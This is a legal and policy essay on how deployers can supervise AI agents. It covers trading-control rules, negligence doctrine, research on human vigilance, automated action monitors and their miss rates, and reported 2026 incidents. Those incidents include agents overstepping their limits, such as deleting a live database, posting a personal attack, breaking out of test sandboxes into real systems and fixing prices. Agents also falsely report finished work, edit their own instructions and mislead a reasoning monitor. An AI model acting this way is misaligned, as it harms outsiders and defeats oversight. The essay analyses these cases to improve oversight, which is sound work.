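The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

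EU rules that took effect in January 2018 add duties that apply while the program is running. The trader in charge and a separate risk-control function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a "kill function" that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders.

The best-known case under the American rule concerns Knight Capital, then one of the largest brokers in US shares. The timeline comes from the SEC's order against the firm.

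| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using an old trading function called Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers. |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and does not retest the function. |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new software on seven of eight servers and misses the eighth. Nobody checks the work. |
| 1 August 2012, about 8 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff emails that mention Power Peg and an error. It sends 97 before trading opens, and nobody acts on them. |
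| 9.30 a.m. | Trading opens. New customer orders activate Power Peg on the eighth server, which sends orders to the market without stopping. |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new software from the other seven servers, which activates Power Peg there too. Knight tries to fill 212 customer orders and makes more than 4 million trades. |
| Afterwards | Knight loses more than $460 million and needs a rescue by outside investors. |
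| 16 October 2013 | The SEC announces a $12 million penalty, in its first case under the market access rule. |

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders left its system, where comparing them with the customers' original orders would have exposed the error. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Staff were supposed to notice problems on a screen that produced no automatic alerts. Knight also had no written procedure requiring a second person to check new software. It lacked adequate guidance for emergencies, which helps explain why its staff made things worse.

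Knight itself bore nearly all of the loss. This counts against the view that making deployers pay is enough to make them careful, because Knight already stood to pay for its mistakes and still missed some very cheap precautions. But the written rule, which had been in effect for about a year, did not prevent the disaster either. It was most clearly useful afterwards, when the SEC could compare Knight's controls with a known list and impose a penalty without waiting for a customer to sue.

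Much of this would apply to the wholesaler. A card limit enforced by the bank works even when nobody is awake, while one that appears only in a policy document is like Knight's $2 million limit. A log that nobody reads is like the 97 emails. Someone should also practise stopping the agent, because switching off the wrong component can make things worse.

The comparison with trading rules is weaker for tasks that cannot be reduced to numbers. A trading program sends orders with a price and a quantity, so a computer can easily recognise one that is too large. An automatic rule that blocks a misleading email to a supplier but allows a firm one is much harder to write. The trading rules also apply to licensed firms with compliance departments, while a small wholesaler may have only the stock manager to supervise its agent.

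### Do written rules age too quickly?

One objection is that legislators cannot keep up with agents. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for recruitment agents will start more than six and a half years later. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but leaves Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged.

Under the Act, the European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it without new legislation. If purchasing agents began to cause serious trouble, the Commission could consider adding them, but only if they met the Act's conditions. This power does not let the Commission change what deployers of listed systems must do.

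A better reply is to write duties that don't depend on a particular technology. The market access rule requires limits and leaves brokers to set most of the figures, so it has not needed rewriting with each new trading method. A similar rule for agents might require every deployer to set a spending limit that the agent cannot change, without mentioning language models.

General wording, however, gives up some of the certainty that justified written duties. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% could not be clearly classified under the Act's risk categories. A deployer that cannot tell whether the duties apply to it is not much better off than one waiting for a court to decide. Precise rules are probably best suited to the few precautions that make sense for almost any agent, such as a working off switch, while a standard of reasonable care can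 govern the rest.

### Do they reward paperwork?

Another objection is that businesses will produce documents instead of supervising. Knight's chief executive signed an annual certificate, but the SEC found it defective because it did not certify that the firm's controls complied with the rule.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns of the same problem under Article 26. Businesses tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, when they need to show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Logs can also be inadequate evidence. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a record of inputs, outputs and tool calls can miss failures in how people delegated or oversaw the work. A wholesaler could therefore keep a complete technical log that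 does not show whether anybody supervised the agent.

Regulators can reduce the problem by testing performance. An inspector could time how long the stock manager takes to stop the agent, or send a harmless but oversized order through a test account to see whether the limit blocks it. This takes more staff and expertise than reading a policy, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that European authorities have enough of either. Some paperwork is still useful. If Knight had written down who should check new software, somebody might have noticed the eighth server.

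### Does compliance protect a deployer from a negligence claim?

In most American states, a business that has followed a safety statute can use this as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still decide that a reasonable business would have done more. The US Supreme Court likewise held in *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), after a train killed a man at a street crossing in Detroit, that a railway could be negligent for failing to post a flagman even where no statute required one, because legislators could not settle in advance what ordinary care would require at every crossing.

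Breaking a statute matters more because many American courts treat the breach as proof of carelessness if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that type of victim. This doctrine is called negligence *per se*. If a law required a limit on agents' access to other companies' systems and the wholesaler had not set one, the importer would no longer have to argue about what a reasonable wholesaler does, but it would still have to prove that the breach caused its loss.

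A legislature can make compliance a defence. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence to certain negligence claims over data breaches. Federal law can also displace state claims that conflict with it. A compliance defence would encourage small deployers to follow the rules, but it would leave some victims without a remedy if the rules were weak or out of date.

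The AI Act gives deployers no such protection, because Article 26 leaves their other obligations under EU and national law intact. The Act also gives injured people no claim for damages. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume that a deployer's failure to follow the instructions or monitor a high-risk system caused the harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The effect of a breach on liability therefore depends on national law. In Germany, for example, breaking a statute meant to protect the injured person can support a claim for damages, but it is unsettled whether Article 26 is such a statute.

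Voluntary guidance has less weight than a statute but can still be useful evidence. If the wholesaler had followed Singapore's framework, it could show a court the framework and its own records of testing and approvals. The importer's lawyer would respond with the log from the second week, in which the manager read about the guessed passwords. Evidence that the wholesaler followed the framework would not explain why the manager then did nothing.

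## The view that a duty to watch cannot be met

Sceptics doubt that anybody at the wholesaler can supervise the agent effectively, although negligence law, the AI Act and Singapore's framework all rely on this. They argue that a stock manager who has seen thousands of sensible orders will stop checking them closely and will probably miss a bad one. On this view, a duty to watch does little to protect the importer and mostly ensures that there is somebody to blame after the break-in.

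### The person nearest the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this worry its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the person operating an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

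One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the reading the operators relied on instead was wrong. The plant's managers had also tolerated clogged filters for weeks.

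The stock manager could end up in a similar position. The software firm designed the log, the AI company trained the model, and the wholesaler's owners decided that one person could supervise the agent on top of other work. If the importer sues, the wholesaler will normally have to pay for the manager's carelessness, but the manager may lose their job. The wholesaler has a weaker claim to be the crumple zone for the two developers, because it chose what the agent could access and how much staff time to spend supervising it.

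Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a regulator who requires something people cannot reliably do is in effect requiring them to break the law. Htin tests this with the Learned Hand formula, under which a person is negligent for failing to take a precaution if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A hospital may use an AI tool because it finds tumours in patterns that no doctor can see. Asking the doctor to verify its findings then imposes a practically infinite burden. A court might conclude that nobody was negligent and leave the patient without compensation, or reason backwards from the accident and decide that somebody must have been careless.

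The formula gives a less drastic result for the wholesaler. Watching the agent around the clock for a 30-day month would take 720 hours. At $25 an hour (an invented wage), that is $18,000 to prevent an expected loss of $1,000, so under the formula the wholesaler would not have to do it. Skimming the log every morning cost $300 in the earlier example and prevented $600 of losses, so a careful wholesaler should do it. But the $600 figure depends on the manager continuing to notice problems. If the manager's attention fades until skimming prevents only $200 of losses, it costs more than it saves, and failing to skim is no longer negligent.

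### Radar screens and cockpits

Psychologists have studied fading attention since the Second World War. In 1943 Norman Mackworth began investigating why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double jump. Over two hours, their accuracy fell steeply in the first half-hour and then more slowly, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

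Researchers still disagree about the cause. Hemmerich and colleagues describe evidence that watchers sometimes become less willing to report a doubtful signal, even when they can see it as well as before. If that is part of the cause, stronger incentives, such as liability, might help a little.

The stock manager also has other work to do, which probably makes matters worse. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system looked for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed the same for some of them and alternated every ten minutes between low and high for others. After about 20 minutes, the first group was much worse than the second at spotting malfunctions that the system had missed. When monitoring was the only task, however, people did it very well. An employer can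 therefore get good supervision for at least half an hour, the length of a session, by paying somebody to do nothing else, but few businesses would buy an agent if they also had to pay somebody just to watch it.

A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence. Skitka reports in *Automation* on an experiment for NASA in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map during simulated flights. Half of them had a computer aid that told them when to act, and the researchers warned these students that the aid made mistakes but the gauges did not. When the aid failed to report six events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

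The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. The wholesaler might likewise make fewer purchasing mistakes with an agent but be much less likely to notice those that remain.

### People checking AI agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies by researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft, each with 12 people, using an AI agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants supervised the agent while it did small tasks, such as working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in an online food order and believed it, although the basket contained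 only two.

The researchers then built a clearer display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Many justified a wrong answer by saying the agent's process had looked reasonable. A clearer log could therefore make the manager more confident without making the wholesaler much safer.

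Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. Although the researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions, participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

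An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When the agent had visibly failed in the previous task, they caught 12 of 24 hidden faults. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, the manager may read the log properly for a day or two after an angry email from a supplier.

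Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve or refuse the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

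This strongly supports the sceptics, with two reservations. The testers worked in a mock environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing human approval with an automated check. A manager whose employer's money is at stake would probably be more careful, but nobody knows by how much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the broader criticism that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

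The long-term effects may be worse than those an afternoon's experiment can show. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills that oversight requires, because people who approve work all day no longer practise doing it. After a year, the stock manager may be less able to tell whether a rice order is normal. Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to rotate their overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and maintain their knowledge of the job. A wholesaler with one stock manager can't rotate anybody, but the manager could place some of each week's orders by hand.

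### What experienced users do

Real use looks somewhat better than the experiments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. That could be the complacency that the sceptics predict, but the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary, and it argues that laws should not require approval of every action.

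The conclusion is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of safety. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm to an outsider was not among the common reasons. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, and somebody was usually close by to interrupt, whereas the wholesaler's agent works through the night.

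People's responses to different kinds of request are a more useful clue. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of whole plans. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly to be expected. Still, people seem more willing to think about a request when it is big enough to be worth the effort. The manager might approve a hundred emails without reading them but object to a plan to replace the rice supplier.

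IMDA's group reached a similar view. It worried about constant monitoring mainly for ordinary users such as Alice, but it also accepted that meaningful human involvement becomes harder to sustain as agents get faster and more complex. It suggested that deployers involve humans in routine, low-risk actions only by exception and keep human authorisation for significant ones.

### When a driver stops watching

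Courts and legislators have already faced this problem with cars. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software failed to classify her correctly. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

Federal accident investigators found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause. They also criticised Uber, which had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one and had done too little to guard against complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The driver, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with the victim's family.

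Htin considers the driver a "liability sponge" who took the blame for a badly designed system. This is partly right, because Uber had given one person a dull job that people are known to do badly. But she had also chosen to watch a show, so the case doesn't clearly show attention fading by itself. A court can distinguish a manager who never opens the log from one who reads a hundred entries and misses the next. The first manager has been careless even if the sceptics are right about everything else.

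In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver had taken his eyes off the road to look for a dropped phone, and the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla. The plaintiffs argued that the company had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and let them use it on roads it was not designed for. The jury set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict and said it would appeal. If the verdict stands, it suggests that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by telling its customers to pay attention.

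In Britain, by contrast, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") generally commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. A government-approved company is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. The user must still insure the car and take over when it gives proper warning. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

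The immunity concerns criminal offences. Under a separate British statute from 2018, the insurer first compensates the victims of a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist can therefore be compensated without proving that anybody should have been watching.

Something similar could work for purchasing agents. It would be easier in one respect, because an agent can usually hold an order until morning with little harm, while a car on a motorway has to give its user time to take over. But the British rule depends on an official finding that the car is safe without supervision. No public body makes such a finding for the wholesaler's agent, so excusing the manager from watching it would remove a safeguard without replacing it. The importer would also need something like the compulsory insurance that covers the cyclist.

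### Automated monitors

Software can do most of the watching instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains one such system. One check scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions that an outsider may have planted in a web page or file. Another examines what the agent is about to do:

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder.
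- For the rest, a separate model reads the user's messages and the proposed action. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something.
- A quick first filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower second look decides whether to block it.
- If the monitor blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person.

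In the experiment with the paid testers, this monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and would have allowed only six that they stopped.

The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the monitor missed, so adding a person's approval to the monitor would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. The testers did not have the monitor's help, and *Automation* suggests that people who do have such help become even less likely to notice what it misses. A manager who reviews everything the monitor has passed will probably add very little.

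The manager's time is better spent on what the monitor flags. In earlier tests, Anthropic ran the monitor on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. If the wholesaler's agent takes 100 actions a day, or about 3,000 a month, and the same rate applies, the manager will get about 12 false alarms a month. One person can investigate 12 alarms properly, but nobody could do that for 3,000 actions.

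The monitor did worse on real misbehaviour, missing 17% when Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. This could be a serious weakness for the wholesaler, whose instruction to keep the warehouse supplied might seem to authorise many actions. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* also reports that the monitor missed most of the unsafe actions in a test built around ambiguous permissions.

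Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that the automated check is the better method. But he points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because that limit doesn't depend on a person's attention or a monitor's judgement.

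### What companies say they monitor

Anthropic says the monitor is the default for all its internal use of Claude Code. In one internal case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but the monitor stopped it. Among Anthropic's customers, the software firm Gusto reports that the monitor blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets research agents run overnight under the monitor and has people review the finished work in the morning. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

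A model developer may see much less of an agent that another company has built. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link the separate requests such an agent sends to its models, so it can examine single actions but not follow a whole job. It estimated that 80% of these actions came from agents with at least one safeguard and 73% had some human involvement, and it regards both figures as upper limits. If the wholesaler's agent ran on such a model, the AI company might see a password attempt without knowing it was the fortieth that week. The software firm or the wholesaler would have to notice the pattern.

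Companies' accounts of their own monitoring also need outside checks. In October 2026 METR reported that testing had found gaps in one leading AI company's monitoring of its internal agents.

### A duty to arrange supervision

The evidence supports the sceptics' claim that people cannot reliably watch an agent constantly or review long streams of routine actions, but this does not mean deployers should owe no duty to supervise. Htin argues strongly for the sceptical view, yet wants to redefine the duty. Under Htin's proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it assigned someone to oversee an AI system without designing the job around the limits of human attention. The design might include tasks that make the overseer stop and think, and training in how the system fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust enough for people to oversee, and both developers and deployers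 would have to keep monitoring the systems and report failures.

This would move the legal question from the manager's lapse on a particular night to choices the wholesaler made in advance. The importer's lawyer could ask whether the wholesaler had an automated monitor, who received its alarms, and whether that person had the time and authority to act on them. A company can be held responsible for those decisions in a way that a tired employee cannot be for missing a line in a log. The redefined duty also fits the four-minute break-in better, because a monitor that checks each action beforehand might have stopped it. If the software firm had supplied such a monitor and the manager had switched it off because it slowed ordering, the limits of human attention would be no defence.

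## What recorded incidents show about supervision

In 2026 several people and companies published accounts of AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions and harmed somebody. For each incident, a court would want to know what the deployer had authorised, what access the agent had, who was watching, how long passed between the agent exceeding its instructions and the harm, and what would have stopped it. That interval is especially important because it determines whether a person could have intervened.

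### Harm that took hours or days

Someone who was awake could have stopped the agent that committed Sebastian Heyneman to a sponsorship in Davos in January 2026. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from March, the agent texted people connected with the event and had a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland. It then agreed to pay, against Heyneman's instructions. When he told the organisers he didn't have the money, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

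A card limit would not have helped, because the agent did the damage by making a promise. Andrew Lee, whose company built the technology Heyneman used, suggests letting an agent draft any number of emails but not send one without checking first. The wholesaler could apply this rule only to messages that commit it to buy something, and let ordinary price enquiries go out overnight.

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used charting library, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh's own account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, includes a statement from the agent's operator, who later came forward anonymously. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, respond to comments and blog frequently. The agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts,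 which protected the operator's data but did not protect other people. When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator could monitor the agent by reading its blog, but the blog was public, so the operator could see a post only after the agent had published it. Private drafts would have given the operator the same information without the risk of a harmful post going public. Even late supervision could have reduced the harm, because the attack stayed online after the agent posted an apology. The operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

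Shambaugh can't be certain that the agent acted alone. Activity data in another post on The Shamblog show that the attack came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued day and night, which a person would struggle to keep up. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent, and a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack. If the operator ordered it, the problem was not a lack of supervision.

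### Harm that took seconds

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in detail. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details. It found an access token (a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

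The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. A person watching the screen might have noticed the agent searching for a token, but would have had only seconds to understand and cancel the request once the agent sent it.

Railway disputes parts of this account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data. Crane complained that Railway's tokens all carried full access. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletion requests from software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour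 delay to those requests.

The agent in the Australian gym case also acted too quickly for its user to object. The case closely resembles IMDA's invented story about Alice. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, drawing on reporting by the broadcaster ABC, describes how a man called Andrew asked his agent to book a popular class. The agent found it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also cancelled the place of the person at the top of a waitlist, moving Andrew from fourth to third. Andrew told it to undo the cancellation, but the booking system let users cancel other people's places without being able to restore them.

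Andrew was exchanging messages with the agent that evening, so he was supervising it in some sense, but he learned about the cancellation only afterwards. It's less clear what he had asked for before the agent cancelled the place. The Next Web reports that the cancellation came before he asked to move up the list, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he asked first. A complete interaction log would show the order, but the public evidence consists mostly of Andrew's account and the agent's messages, and some commentators doubt that the incident happened at all.

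The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cybersecurity authority, responded by advising individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and not to give them broad access. It also recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users. Of these three checks, only approval would have saved the stranger's place, and only if the software had held the cancellation until Andrew answered.

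### Break-ins during tests

Agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into outside systems while the companies were testing the agents' hacking skills. Both companies were deployers as well as developers in these tests, since they chose the task and were responsible for the limits. The wholesaler might claim not to know how such models work, but OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly do so.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in what it called "a highly isolated environment". The models got out and tried to steal information that would help them do well on a test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, the day before this confirmation, OpenAI had described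 a separate incident in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub before somebody at OpenAI stepped in and paused it.

The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, and the company found a fourth in August. In each case, Anthropic had told a model to break into a fictional target and had said that the model had no internet access. But the test environment, built by an outside firm, Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. One model uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

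These incidents involved seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each, and nobody monitored the logs in real time. The earliest of the three incidents in the first report dated from April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. The fourth incident dated from January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. An ordinary deployer could easily make the same mistake. The wholesaler might assume the software firm had restricted the agent's web access, while the firm assumed the wholesaler would do it.

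In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three. Its new monitors, built to block escapes from test environments, caught this behaviour reliably. Claude Code's automated check would have stopped two of the incidents but mostly failed on the other one. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the upload of malicious software because that reasoning included a persuasive case that the model was in a simulation.

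This last result matters for anyone who plans to supervise an agent by reading its explanations. Anthropic itself made a similar mistake in July, when it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. It then reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence and concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real.

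### Which harms a watcher could have stopped

The table compares the incidents. It counts a confirmation gate as a limit on access, not as live watching.

| Incident | What the deployer authorised | Agent's access | Who was watching | Time from departure to harm | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a maintainer | Fixing bugs, answering comments, blogging | Its own accounts and a public blog | An operator who did not read the post first | Unclear before publication, then days of continuing harm | Approval before publishing; early removal would have limited the harm |
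| Davos sponsorship | Arranging a talk or meetings | Text messages to strangers | Nobody, as the user was asleep | Probably hours | Reading the conversation, or approval before making a commitment |
| PocketOS | A routine task in a test environment | A token that could delete live data | No one in a position to stop the deletion | About nine seconds | A narrower token or a delay before deletion |
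| Gym booking | Booking a class | A booking system that let users cancel others' places | The user, by text message | None, because the cancellation was the harm | Approval before cancelling, or a better check by the booking system |
| OpenAI tests | Hacking inside an isolated environment | Meant to exclude the internet | Not publicly established | Not publicly established | Stronger isolation, possibly a live monitor |
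| Anthropic tests | Hacking a fictional target | The internet, by mistake | Nobody in real time | Runs lasted 10 to 34 hours | Isolation, probably a live monitor |

Live monitoring would have had a realistic chance of stopping the incidents in Davos and in Anthropic's tests. Before the model uploaded its malicious software, for example, it went to considerable trouble to obtain an account and tried to find money for a phone number. A monitor that could stop the run would have had many chances to react, but nobody had arranged for one.

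At PocketOS and the gym, only a limit on access could have prevented the harm. The harm came at practically the same moment as the agent's departure, so having more people watching would have made no difference. Other companies controlled some of these limits. PocketOS could have kept the token somewhere the agent could not read, but only Railway could add a delay, and only the booking company could stop its users from cancelling each other's places.

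Limits can fail too, as OpenAI's isolated environment did, so a deployer that relies on a barrier needs a way to detect when the agent has got past it. Agents that look for ways around obstacles are particularly likely to test a barrier that no one checks anymore.

Railway's 48-hour delay gives a person two days to notice a harm that would otherwise take seconds. The wholesaler could likewise hold large orders until morning, but it could not delay a break-in at another company, such as the importer.

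### Experiments on longer runs

The incidents had many different causes, and experiments can show more clearly what goes wrong when agents run for a long time. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents around the clock for two weeks, each with its own machine, email account and long-term memory. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then tried to make them misbehave.

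Across eleven case studies, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and wasted computing resources in endless loops. One agent, asked to protect a secret, disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a job when the state of the computer contradicted this. The stock manager therefore can't rely on the agent's own reports, and should occasionally check the bank statement or count the tins.

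Shapira and colleagues designed the study to find weaknesses, so it does not show how often those weaknesses would cause trouble in ordinary use. The paper also describes five attempts in which the agents behaved well, for instance by refusing to help send an email under a false name. Although the agents ran continuously, people started most of their actions. The agents could wake themselves every 30 minutes or at scheduled times, but they rarely did so to pursue a project alone, partly because of software faults. The study therefore provides better evidence about excessive access and manipulation by strangers than about agents working independently for a month.

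Two experiments from 2025 come closer to the wholesaler's situation. In *Vending-Bench*, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the testing company Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each run could produce more than 20 million tokens (short fragments of text). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Typically the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and then rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection with when the model ran out of room for earlier text, so a bigger memory might not have prevented them.

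Rauno Arike and colleagues tested goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. They gave each agent a goal, then put it in situations that encouraged it to pursue something else. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version of the test. All the models drifted to some extent, and the drift was linked to their growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier text as the text got longer.

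These models are old, and current ones are probably much better at keeping track of deliveries. But a more capable agent may go wrong in ways that are harder to see. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing during a business test and justified it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. A supervisor would soon notice the empty shelf left by a forgotten order, but could mistake the profits from price-fixing for good performance.

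An agent's written instructions can also change while it works. MJ Rathbun had a file that described its personality and included an invitation to update the text as it learned. The file came to include the line "Don't stand down", and the operator does not know when that line appeared or changed. Shambaugh thinks the agent may have written some of the file itself. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could also edit their own operating instructions. A deployer can prevent such drift fairly easily by keeping the instructions in a file that the agent can read but not alter.

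### How often agents depart

These incidents don't show how often agents depart from their instructions, because people write about the agent that deleted a company's database and not the thousands that fixed a bug and stopped. Some failures don't become news either. A Railway customer posting as johanstivenrengifo reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's own AI agent had deleted a database when asked to look into a connection error, and the post had no replies. Other departures may go unnoticed, like the intrusions that the affected organisations had missed or the lost place on a gym's waitlist.

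For the same reason, the incidents cannot prove that poor supervision caused the harm. Heyneman was asleep when his agent went wrong, but most people whose agents work through the night without incident are asleep too. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers would have to compare the number of departures among similar agents doing similar jobs with and without it.

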